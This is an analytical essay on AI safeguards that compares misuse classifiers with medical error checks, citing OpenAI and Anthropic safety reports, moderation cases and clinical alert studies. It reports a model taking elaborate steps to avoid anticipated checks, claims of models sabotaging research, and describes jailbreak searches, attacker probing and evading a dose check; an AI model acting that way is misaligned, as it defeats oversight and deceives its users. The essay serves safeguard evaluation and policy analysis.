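In the model, a safeguard can also work without being unbreakable if evading it takes more effort than it is worth. OpenAI reasons this way about cyberattacks, which take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with an AI model. If an attacker needed a new trick for each exchange and each trick worked 95% of the time, a run of 100 would succeed only 0.6% of the time. OpenAI therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse. This reasoning is less reassuring for the poisoner's case, since a poisoner may need only one answer.

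### Average accuracy and repeated attempts

For honest error, an average over typical cases is a sensible main test, because passing it doesn't make later questions harder. OpenAI reports scores of 60.5 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8 for GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. A hospital whose questions resemble those in the test can expect a similar improvement. An average can hide a rare fatal mistake, so the hospital should count severe errors separately.

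An attacker who fails can try again, so for misuse it matters more whether the safeguard ever fails. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives an automated attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability a, the model passes with probability (1 − a)^n.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Holds for 10 attempts | Holds for 100 | Holds for 1,000 |
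|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

All three safeguards would score at least 99% on an average-case test. Real attempts aren't independent, so people will do better than the table shows if they learn from each failure, and worse if they keep repeating one bad idea.

Worst-case tests are also harder to run, because the grader has to be right every time. If a grader wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, a perfectly safe model would fail about 39% of tests with 500 attempts. This is part of why OpenAI expects its results to vary more when tests allow many attempts.

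Testing against a fixed list of attacks takes fewer resources, but the list goes out of date. OpenAI used one to test Astra, and took half the attacks from an automated attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the list than Astra. OpenAI says it expected this because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models. An operator can use such a list to check that known vulnerabilities stay fixed, but needs an attacker that adapts to find new ones.

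OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. The best attack hardly affected the model's skill. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the attack and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% under the attack at first and 0% after OpenAI's fixes. The 0% applies only to that attack, and the UK's AI Security Institute found others in every round of its own testing, so even a search this large can't guarantee that the safeguards will hold. The bounty programme for *Constitutional Classifiers++* was also a worst-case test, but people did the searching.

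An equally large search for wrong doses that a dose check misses would mostly find questions no patient asks. The search would make sense only where someone might deliberately attack the check, as Mindgard did with Doctronic's chatbot.

The two jobs also require updates at different speeds. An operator that learns of a new jailbreak wants to fix it within hours, whereas a hospital wants to test any change to its dose check before relying on it. A shared classifier needs retesting on both jobs after every change, which would delay the jailbreak fix.

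### Stricter limits for suspected users

An operator can also make the limit depend on who is asking. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This makes probing harder, because an attacker who is flagged then faces a stricter model. But the attacker can open another account, and an innocent virologist can be flagged by mistake and face the stricter limit. In the million-turn example, more than nine in ten misuse flags were false, so tightening the limit after a single flag would mostly affect innocent people.

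Limits that depend on the user also make sense for honest error, though for a different reason. A patient with weak kidneys needs a stricter dose check because the same mistake would hurt him more. OpenAI similarly applies stricter thresholds to Astra's users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders.

A single label for "high-risk users" would therefore be a mistake, because it would cover both the frail patient and the suspected poisoner. The patient would get more refusals instead of the more careful answers he needs.

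### What an explanation gives away

A clinician who sees a warning about a dose needs to know the reason for it, because the software may have used last year's kidney test or lacked a record that the patient has taken the drug safely for years. Without a reason, the clinician can only follow the warning or ignore it.

US regulation gives developers a motive to explain their software's recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate some decision-support software for health professionals as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision instead of directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so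 that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's nonbinding *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends how to meet the fourth criterion. Developers should describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs and how it reaches its recommendations. They should also describe the data behind the software, so that clinicians can judge whether it fits their own patients, and report how well the software performed in clinical studies. The output should point out problems in a patient's record, such as missing or unexpected values. The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything.

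The FDA treats software that advises patients as a device, however well it explains its advice. The device exemption therefore doesn't cover the hospital's chatbot for heart patients, but it might cover a tool that warns the hospital's pharmacists about doses. The guidance also doesn't require an operator to explain a misuse filter, which makes no clinical recommendations. The conflict arises when one system both warns about doses and filters misuse under a single policy on explanations.

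Even without attackers, developers have found the fourth criterion difficult. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the problem of telling clinicians enough without disclosing proprietary information. The rules may also change for generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and sets no policy. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

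Explanations are also useful to attackers. If a spam filter gave its reasons, a spammer would learn that "free" and "pills" were the problem. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, notes that making a guardrail easier to interpret may open new ways to attack it. OpenAI's experience supports this. The company showed outside testers of GPT-5.6 the safety monitor's reasoning and verdicts in real time, and says this let them probe weak points "far more systematically" than they could have through the ordinary product. That is the company's judgement, not a controlled comparison, but OpenAI acts on it by keeping details that could help attackers out of its public reports.

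Explaining some checks helps an attacker very little, which narrows the conflict. Suppose an attacker plants a false dose on a web page, knowing that the dose check blocks anything above the leaflet's limit of 20 milligrams. The attacker can get past the check with 19, which may still be wrong for the patient but is much less dangerous than 60, so evading the check means giving up most of the harm. Explaining a misuse classifier helps an attacker more, because the classifier relies partly on wording, which an attacker can often change while asking for the same thing. An operator can therefore explain a check freely when getting past it would make the attack much less harmful, and should say less about other checks.

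### Can one layer do both?

The simplest solution is to give different people different messages. When the dose check flags a reply, the pharmacist sees the leaflet's limit and the patient's kidney function. When the misuse check blocks one, the user sees a short refusal, and the security team gets the full reasons. This again requires separate scores. A user who gets the short refusal can still tell which check blocked the reply. This seems minor, but it means the operator can't keep everything secret while explaining some of its decisions.

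Rate limits lower an attacker's chance of getting past the detector by restricting the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone with 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time, and someone with 10 attempts about 10% of the time. But if the limit is 10 attempts per account, an attacker with ten accounts still gets 100. The limit also has to count people separately when they share a connection, or one attacker could lock out a whole hospital. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without blocking everyone else.

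Verified accounts go further, because the operator can show more to people whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI's programmes for biology and cybersecurity give approved users wider access, though OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Individual members of the cybersecurity programme must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, presumably because attackers have more reason to steal a verified account. A hospital already has staff logins, so it could show full explanations to its pharmacists at little extra cost. But most patients have no professional status to verify, and an insider with bad intentions would pass the check.

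Together, these measures let one layer serve both purposes acceptably, as long as it can identify which check raised the flag and who is reading the message.

### Errors that shift and honest people who adapt

Errors aren't completely stable. A new version of the chatbot makes different mistakes, a new group of patients asks different questions, and a drug company revises a leaflet. OpenAI acknowledges that its forecasts of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the content rules can be inaccurate when the mix of traffic changes.

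Drift of this kind can ruin a detector as thoroughly as an attacker can, but it isn't directed at the detector's weak points. Dalvi and colleagues trained their filters on the linguistics mailing list and tested them on a different collection of email, about conferences and jobs. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection, whereas the spammer who added words had beaten the ordinary filter completely. The comparison is rough and doesn't prove that drift is harmless, because a new chatbot could easily be a bigger change than a new mailing list.

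An operator can usually keep up with drift by testing on fresh samples. About 300 confirmed errors are enough to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within roughly five percentage points. If 5% of replies contain errors, finding 300 means checking about 6,000 replies, ideally after every model change.

A developer can also accidentally make errors adapt to the detector. Training a chatbot to score well on the error detector rewards correct answers, but also wrong answers the detector misses. After enough training, the remaining errors would tend to be those the detector misses. There are signs that current models can work around checks. When the AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossible targets, the model sometimes took more elaborate steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it anticipated. This behavior is closer to misalignment than to honest error, but it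 is a good reason to keep some error tests out of training.

Honest users adapt too. A nurse whose question about overdoses gets blocked will probably reword it, much as clinicians learn to work around drug alerts. Dalvi and colleagues' model leaves this out because they assume that innocent messages never change. An adversary-aware misuse filter that treats rewording as a sign of guilt would therefore count the nurse's rewording as evidence of misuse, even though the filter's own error prompted it.

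Suppose a misuse detector blocks 1,090 requests, of which 90 are real misuse, as in the million-turn example. If 90% of the misusers and 30% of the honest users reword their requests and try again, that makes 81 misusers and 300 honest users. Rewording is evidence of misuse, because it raises the chance that a blocked user is a misuser from 8% to 21%, but nearly four in five of the people who reword mean no harm.

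Rewording a blocked question can also cause the errors that the other detector is meant to catch. If a patient suspects that mentioning an overdose got her question blocked, she may leave out that she has already taken four tablets. The chatbot may then give her an answer that is right for somebody who has taken none. An operator can reduce this risk by giving blocked users a legitimate alternative to rewording. OpenAI lets users blocked by GPT-5.6's safeguards retry on a less capable model, which suits a programmer with a harmless question better than a patient who needs an accurate dose.

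Not all misuse adapts to the detector. Someone who asks for an insulting message in anger may give up after one refusal because trying again isn't worth the effort. Average accuracy is a reasonable way to test a classifier on this kind of misuse, so the choice of test should depend on how persistent the likely attackers are, not only on whether they mean harm.

### Evidence that would settle the point

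To find out how much adaptation matters, an operator could freeze a misuse detector and an error detector for six months and measure the sensitivity of both every month. The chatbot would also have to stay the same, because changes to it would confuse the comparison. The operator could test the error detector on random samples of traffic. Real misuse is too rare for that, so the operator could test the misuse detector with paid attackers who could build on one another's discoveries. If both detectors lost sensitivity at about the same rate, the case for testing and maintaining them separately would be much weaker.

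Resolving the conflict over explanations requires a trial with both attackers and clinicians. The operator would randomly give attackers no explanation, a general one or a full one, and count how many attempts they needed to get a harmful answer. It would give clinicians the same three options and count how often they correctly accepted or rejected a warning. If full explanations helped clinicians a lot and attackers very little, the operator could give everyone the same message. If they helped both groups, the operator would need to control who sees them.

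No published study appears to measure how often honest users reword blocked questions, or what they leave out when they do. An operator could learn this from its own logs by sampling harmless requests it had blocked and reading what the same users typed next. If many users dropped facts that affect the answer, the operator would have to attribute some honest errors to its misuse filter.

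## Who pays for false alarms and misses: evidence from content moderation

Misuse detectors and error detectors can both raise false alarms and miss real cases, and each kind of mistake tends to hurt a different person.

| Mistake | Who mainly pays | Example | Does the operator hear about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed misuse | Third parties | The poisoner's uncle | Seldom, unless the police trace the crime to the chatbot |
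| Missed error | The user or patient | A man takes twice the safe dose | Only if somebody connects the harm to the answer |
| False misuse alarm | An honest user | A nurse asks about overdoses and gets a refusal | Often, because the user sees the block |
| False error alarm | Whoever checks the reply | A pharmacist spends five minutes on a correct dose | Yes, if its own staff do the checking |

The last column matters because companies tend to fix the problems they hear about. A blocked nurse can complain in public, but a patient who believes a wrong dose doesn't know there is an error to report, and the uncle never used the chatbot. An operator that set its thresholds by complaints alone would probably block too little.

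### Hay fever and bioweapons

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's outputs). Requests that triggered a classifier went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users of Anthropic's apps saw a notice of the switch. Anthropic deliberately made the biology classifier so broad at launch that it blocked almost every biology query.

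IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by The Verge, lists questions that Fable 5 wouldn't answer, including what a cell membrane is, what causes hay fever and how asthma medicines work. The model was less restrictive about chemistry, and briefly explained what the explosive TNT is, though not how to make it. Opus 4.8 fully answered nearly everything that Fable 5 refused.

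Anthropic's worry came from tests of the same underlying model without these safeguards. In one exercise described in the system card, six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI expert to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours, and expert graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but found this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

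That is a good reason to restrict advanced biology, but not to refuse questions about hay fever, which any school textbook explains. Under the cost rule, a catastrophic miss justifies blocking even when misuse is very unlikely, but only where the block prevents some harm. Anthropic argued that a more precise classifier needed further research, which would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. It didn't argue that the answers about hay fever were dangerous. In the system card, the company acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. In effect, people with health and biology questions used a weaker model for about two months so that everyone else could have the stronger one early.

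How much the redirected users lost depends on how much worse the weaker model's answers were. Suppose Fable 5 gets 4% of ordinary health questions wrong and Opus 4.8, the weaker model, gets 5% wrong. If the filter redirected 100,000 harmless health questions, it would cause 1,000 extra wrong answers. These would be honest errors, but an error detector's records wouldn't show that a misuse filter had caused them. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the two models' error rates on the questions it redirected.

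The loss was greater for people who used Fable 5 through other companies' software. Anthropic's API had no fallback by default, so if a developer hadn't set one up, the user got no answer.

### What an average of under 5% leaves out

Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This sounds like a small burden, and for most users it was. But the average covers all sessions and all the safeguards together, so it's compatible with a very high rate for one group. The figures in this example are invented:

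| Subject of session | Sessions | Share with a fallback | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and biology | 3,000 | 90% | 2,700 |
| Everything else | 97,000 | 1.5% | 1,455 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4.2% | 4,155 |

A biology student in this example would find the model almost useless for coursework, while the company could truthfully report a rate of 4.2%.

An unsigned test posted online, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests that the real pattern was similar. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test, to Fable 5, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43: all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The safeguards blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or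 computer security, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

This test is only a lead until somebody establishes who ran it or repeats it. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many biology questions the tester included. The tester concluded that the classifier fired more readily on school biology than on virology, but with 15 questions per subject, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The broad pattern is more believable because it matches The Verge's results and Anthropic's account of what it blocked.

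The block also affected people who weren't asking about biology. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to plan a rewrite of salmon in another programming language. The safeguards immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already used Opus models for several similar rewrites. The task was ordinary software engineering, but the description was presumably full of words about genes, and a filter that screens for subject matter can easily mistake such a request for a biology question.

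Not every critic thought the blocks ruined the product. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but still judged Fable 5 clearly the best model. Both views of the product make sense, because the blocks hurt some users much more than others.

Anthropic also placed a burden on everyone when it began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers. It did so partly to detect attacks that span many requests and partly to find false alarms. It promised not to train on the data and to log any human access. After businesses raised concerns, it announced a system that lets companies store the data on their own infrastructure.

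### After the August retraining

The August retraining cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes it as a careful bet on a tension the whole industry faces. After the retraining, most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork got through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

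If people asked the same mix of questions before and after the classifier changed, and the new classifier still blocked everything harmful or dual-use, then the 85% figure implies that at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were for requests Anthropic now considers acceptable. The old classifier's precision would then have been at most 15% by the company's own standard. Its precision for actual misuse would have been far lower, because most people who ask dual-use questions are honest too.

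But Anthropic has described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by that much. *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the later description is the accurate one, the figure doesn't measure how often researchers were blocked before or after the change.

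The August announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but "generally" could mean 99% or 90% of the time. The company counted the benefit to honest users but not any new risk to third parties. There may be no new risk, since a better classifier can reduce both false alarms and misses, and Anthropic may have a security reason for withholding the miss rate. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the retraining helped honest users partly by increasing the risk to the public.

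Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, seems to have changed little for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives no new false alarm rate, and the company still sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Cybersecurity had changed more in September, when Fable 5.1 began helping people find software vulnerabilities and the cyber safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

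The gap between the two models has grown, however. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and the original Fable 5 scored 24.7%, so a scientist whose request went to Opus 5 in August may have lost very little. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%. A scientist who gets Opus 5 today is using a model that did less than half as well on this test. The classifier could raise exactly as many false alarms as before, and each would cost more. (The test covers science in general and says little about a patient's question on hay fever.)

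### Charging for a blocked request

False alarms also cost some honest users money. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It doesn't charge when other classifiers, such as the one for cyberattacks, block a request at that stage. If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the user pays for the input and any output already written. An answer from the fallback model costs extra, although Anthropic credits part of the cost of switching.

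The company does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It chose the categories where it found the lowest false positive rates, but it doesn't give those rates. They are the lowest only relative to its other classifiers, so they could still be high.

A person billed for a blocked request would pay little. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a question of 2,000 tokens costs two cents, and a research file of 100,000 tokens costs a dollar. But such small charges would also do little to deter attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports roughly 198,000 attack attempts by testers. If each had used 2,000 tokens and Anthropic had blocked and billed every one, the bill would have been about $3,960, much less than the top bounty of $35,000. The charge would discourage somebody running millions of automated attacks more than a determined expert.

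With a flat charge per flag, honest users could pay a large part of the total. In the million-turn example, the misuse detector flagged about 1,000 harmless turns and 90 real cases, so more than 90% of the revenue would come from honest users. Attackers probe repeatedly, which would raise their share. A fairer scheme could refund the charge when a reviewer finds that the block was wrong, or make the first few blocks on an account free.

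### Who can get verified

Anthropic's remedy for professionals is to verify them. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers Mythos, a version of the model with looser biology safeguards. The company worked with the US government to develop access to Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities. In September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic wanted to expand access in the US and abroad.

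The equivalent for cybersecurity is further along. Since October 6, 2026, Anthropic has offered three levels of access on any paid plan. Anthropic (2026) told a customer by email that approved users who still get blocked can fill in a form to have staff review that specific block. Ransomware development remains prohibited for everyone.

OpenAI similarly offers a *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

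A programme that checks who is asking would probably help a university virology lab more than any threshold, though the lab has to spend time on an application. A retired biologist or a small foreign company may have trouble qualifying, even though their questions are harmless. The programme also suits Patro's request badly, because few programmers would expect to need approval for biology work to translate their own code.

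### Limits that users can't see

Users who see a fallback notice at least know that something happened. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic dropped a less visible kind of restriction shortly after Fable 5's launch. AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic later listed a narrow set of AI-development tasks among those that lead to a visible switch.

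Similar complaints returned in November with Fable 5.2. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when it serves the model. But he added that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, such as its work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip.

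Schirano's complaint doesn't establish sabotage, since models also make ordinary mistakes in difficult research. But a user can't tell those mistakes from the effects of a safeguard. When a developer weakens a skill in training to prevent misuse, the user gets a poor answer with no notice and no way to appeal. The operator can't count false alarms either, because no classifier flags the request. If a safeguard has to make a model worse for some purposes, a visible block is easier to measure and correct.

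### Photos for a doctor

A false misuse alarm can harm people far more than a weaker answer would. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed an infection in his toddler's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures for a doctor to review before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. Two days after the father took the photos, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that it said might be illegal.

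Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022, using only the father's first name, Mark. His phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Older tools compare images with a database of known abuse, but this classifier could also recognise images that nobody had catalogued. An employee then reviewed the photos and agreed. Google reported Mark to the US clearing house for such cases, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation.

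Mark lost years of email and photographs, as well as his phone number, because Google was also his mobile provider. The police investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach him, because his number and email address no longer worked. Mark appealed to Google again with the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account. The company told Hill that its reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness in the photos, and that it also considered an older family video in the account a problem. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had lost his account that month in much the same way.

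We can't estimate an error rate from two cases. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021, and outsiders don't know how many of those decisions were wrong. If one in 1,000 was wrong, Google disabled about 270 accounts by mistake. A miss is also terrible here, because children may remain with an abuser. Google could reasonably tolerate some false alarms, but the case for keeping the account closed after the police had cleared him is much weaker.

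The human reviewer didn't prevent the mistake, because reviewers see the image and the flag but not the nurse's request. Medical experts had trained Google's reviewers in what to look for, but the reviewers couldn't tell from the picture alone why someone had taken it.

### A breast cancer campaign on Instagram

In October 2020 a woman in Brazil posted an image on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with descriptions in Portuguese, and five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. An automated system removed the post, even though Facebook's rules on nudity allowed such photographs for health purposes.

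The woman appealed, and the case eventually reached the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its moderation decisions. Once the Board chose the case, Facebook restored the post, admitted the mistake and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, in January 2021. It found that the system had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in the image, and that a lack of human oversight had let the error stand. It recommended that Facebook tell people when a machine has removed their post, let them appeal to a person in some cases, and regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals.

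The company, by then called Meta, improved its detection of text about breast cancer. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers about 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed, so the original mistake was not a rare one. The fix did not end the problem. In a later case, Meta removed a video that taught women to examine their own breasts, and restored it only after the Board asked about it.

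Such a removal can also hurt people other than the poster. A woman who would have recognised a symptom from the picture never sees it, and she doesn't know what she missed. The simple division in the cost table leaves out this harm that false misuse alarms can do to third parties.

### Meta's change in January 2025

Platforms can also decide to accept more misses. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would concentrate automated scanning on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, it would wait for somebody to report the post. It would also require more confidence before removing anything. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals the month before might have been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, acknowledged that the company would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent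 people's posts.

Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the US fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta called these increases small, and they are small as shares of all views, but a rise from 0.065% to 0.09% means another 250,000 views of violent content for every billion views. Harassment may also be concentrated on a few targets, which an average over all views would not show.

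The drop in mistakes is hard to interpret as well, because Meta would make fewer mistakes if it removed fewer posts with the same accuracy. If 15% of removals were wrong, halving removals from a million to 500,000 would cut mistakes from 150,000 to 75,000. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Its earlier estimate implied between 80% and 90%. Accuracy may have improved somewhat, though Meta might not have measured it the same way both times.

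Meta drew its line by severity rather than intent, since bullying falls on the less severe side even though it is usually deliberate. This fits the argument for grouping problems by how much harm they do. A breast cancer picture mistaken for ordinary nudity should now be safer, because adult nudity isn't on Meta's list of severe violations, but photos like Mark's would still face automated scanning. The most damaging false accusations come from the categories where platforms are least willing to relax enforcement. In July 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had banned people after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and that three of them got their accounts back after journalists contacted Meta.

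### Would merging have made it worse?

These cases are good evidence that misuse filters burden honest people who have health questions. They give critics of a single classifier no evidence that merging caused the harm, because all of it came from separate detectors. Anthropic's classifier looked for dangerous biology, Google's for child abuse and Instagram's for nudity. None of them also checked whether a medical answer was correct.

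The remedies give some support to using one model for both tasks. Instagram's system improved once it could recognise a health message, and Google had trained its reviewers to look for rashes. A misuse filter with medical knowledge can clear more innocent cases, and an error detector could draw on the same knowledge while producing a separate score.

Merging the detectors could still make matters worse if every flag led to the same response. In the million-turn example, the misuse detector flagged about 1,090 turns, and both detectors together flagged about 83,500. If every flagged user received the message designed for suspected misuse, about 77 times as many people would get it. Nearly all of the extra flags would concern the quality of the chatbot's answer, so the operator would be treating users as suspects because its product might have made a mistake.

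An operator could avoid this by making the shared message mild, such as "we need to check this answer". False alarms would then harm honest users less, but attackers would also lose less from being flagged and might learn that probing the system has no consequences. The strength of the response therefore matters at least as much as whether one classifier or two produced the flag.

### Correcting people and accusing them

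An error flag is about a piece of text. If the pharmacy's dose check holds back a reply, the patient can read the leaflet to see whether the dose was right. A misuse flag suggests something about a person's intention, which nobody can look up, so the person has to explain it. Mark couldn't get his flag overturned even with the support of a doctor, a prescription and a police report.

Even when a block is routine, its wording can suggest that the user broke a rule. In Anthropic's apps, the person who asks about giraffes sees a notice that another model has taken over. In Claude Code, however, the same classifier produced an error message saying that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", according to the unsigned test.

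Platforms also treat deceptive accounts more severely than sincere mistakes, which is fair only if they can tell them apart. When they can't, the severity of the penalty should depend on how easily the operator can undo it. A blocked message delays an innocent user by a few minutes. Losing an account or being reported to the police can affect someone for years, so these penalties need much stronger evidence and a person who will consider the user's reply.

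The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove content and to let users complain. Platforms must not rely on automation alone to decide those complaints. It is less clear whether the same duties apply to private conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic offers most blocked users a feedback button and uses the feedback to improve its classifiers, but it doesn't promise a reply. The company also notes that its checks cover files, search results and connected accounts, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. A user blocked for this reason can't tell what to appeal against.

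Appeals are a poor measure of how many mistakes a system makes. Suppose an operator wrongly blocks 1,000 people, of whom 50 appeal and 40 win. The operator could report that it reverses 80% of those appeals, even though it has corrected only 4% of its mistakes. People who have little time, or who worry about drawing more attention to a medical problem, are probably less likely to appeal.

Error flags need a different process. If a dose check wrongly holds back a correct answer, the patient wants the answer quickly and has no need to clear her name. A pharmacist can resolve this without asking about her motives. Sending her through the procedure for suspected misuse would take longer and require her to prove she meant no harm, when the only question is whether the dose is correct.

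### Data that would settle who pays

An operator could start by reporting false alarms per person and per subject instead of per session. For health questions, it could have clinicians and biosecurity experts judge a random sample of 400 blocked requests, which would measure the share of wrong blocks to within about five percentage points. The operator should also report how many people were wrongly blocked more than once in a month, because ten wrong blocks do more damage if they all fall on one student than if they are spread across ten users.

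To measure misses, it could run the old and new classifiers against the same staged attacks, including some by experts who adapt to each refusal. If publishing the exact rates would help attackers, an outside evaluator could confirm whether sensitivity had fallen by more than an agreed amount. For Fable 5, that would show whether the relief biology users got in August increased the risk to the public.

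The operator would also have to grade the replies people received in place of blocked ones. Clinicians could compare the stronger and weaker models' replies to the same harmless health questions, without knowing which model wrote each one. If the replies were equally good, patients would lose almost nothing when the operator visibly fell back to the weaker model, and a broad misuse filter would be much easier to justify.

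None of this would show the effect of merging. To measure it, the operator would have to randomly assign users to a merged detector or to separate ones, with sensitivity to misuse and to error matched across the two groups. After a flag, half of each group would get a neutral message and half would get one that mentions a possible violation. The operator could then count how many honest users with health questions were blocked, gave up or came back with fewer details. If the merged detector did no worse than the separate ones under the neutral message but much worse under the accusing one, the operator could fix the problem by changing the message rather than building a second detector.

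## What happens when warnings are mixed: evidence from clinical decision support

Hospital software has warned clinicians about possible mistakes for decades, often mixing serious warnings with trivial ones. Research on this software, known as clinical decision support, is the best available evidence of how mixed warnings affect the people who read them. The comparison with AI moderation is weak in one important way, because clinical alerts mostly catch a clinician's errors, not a model's. The clinician reading the alert usually wrote the prescription and knows things about the patient that the software doesn't, an advantage that a patient reading a warning about a chatbot's answer rarely has.

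Clinical alerts mix serious errors with minor ones, whereas a merged AI classifier would mix errors with misuse. We can therefore learn more from these alerts about whether people pay attention to mixed warnings than about whether such warnings make them suspect someone of misuse. Opioid risk scores are more like a merged classifier, because a doctor can read the same score as a sign that the patient is in danger or that the patient is being dishonest.

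### How often clinicians override alerts

Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, recalls that doctors at Erasmus MC, a Dutch university hospital, complained about useless drug alerts and admitted to dismissing many unread. The thesis reprints a 2006 review of 17 papers, in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, meaning they went ahead despite the warning. They overrode only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings.

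Override rates in later studies are no lower. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that clinicians at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023.

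An override isn't always a mistake. The patient may have taken the drug safely before, or may need it enough that the doctor accepts the risk and monitors for side effects. In one study in the 2006 review, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert. In another, at a New York hospital, doctors overrode 48% of the correct warnings about doses for patients with kidney problems. In the three studies that checked, between 2.3% and 6% of overrides were followed by harm to the patient. Two of these also checked whether the harm was preventable. One found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

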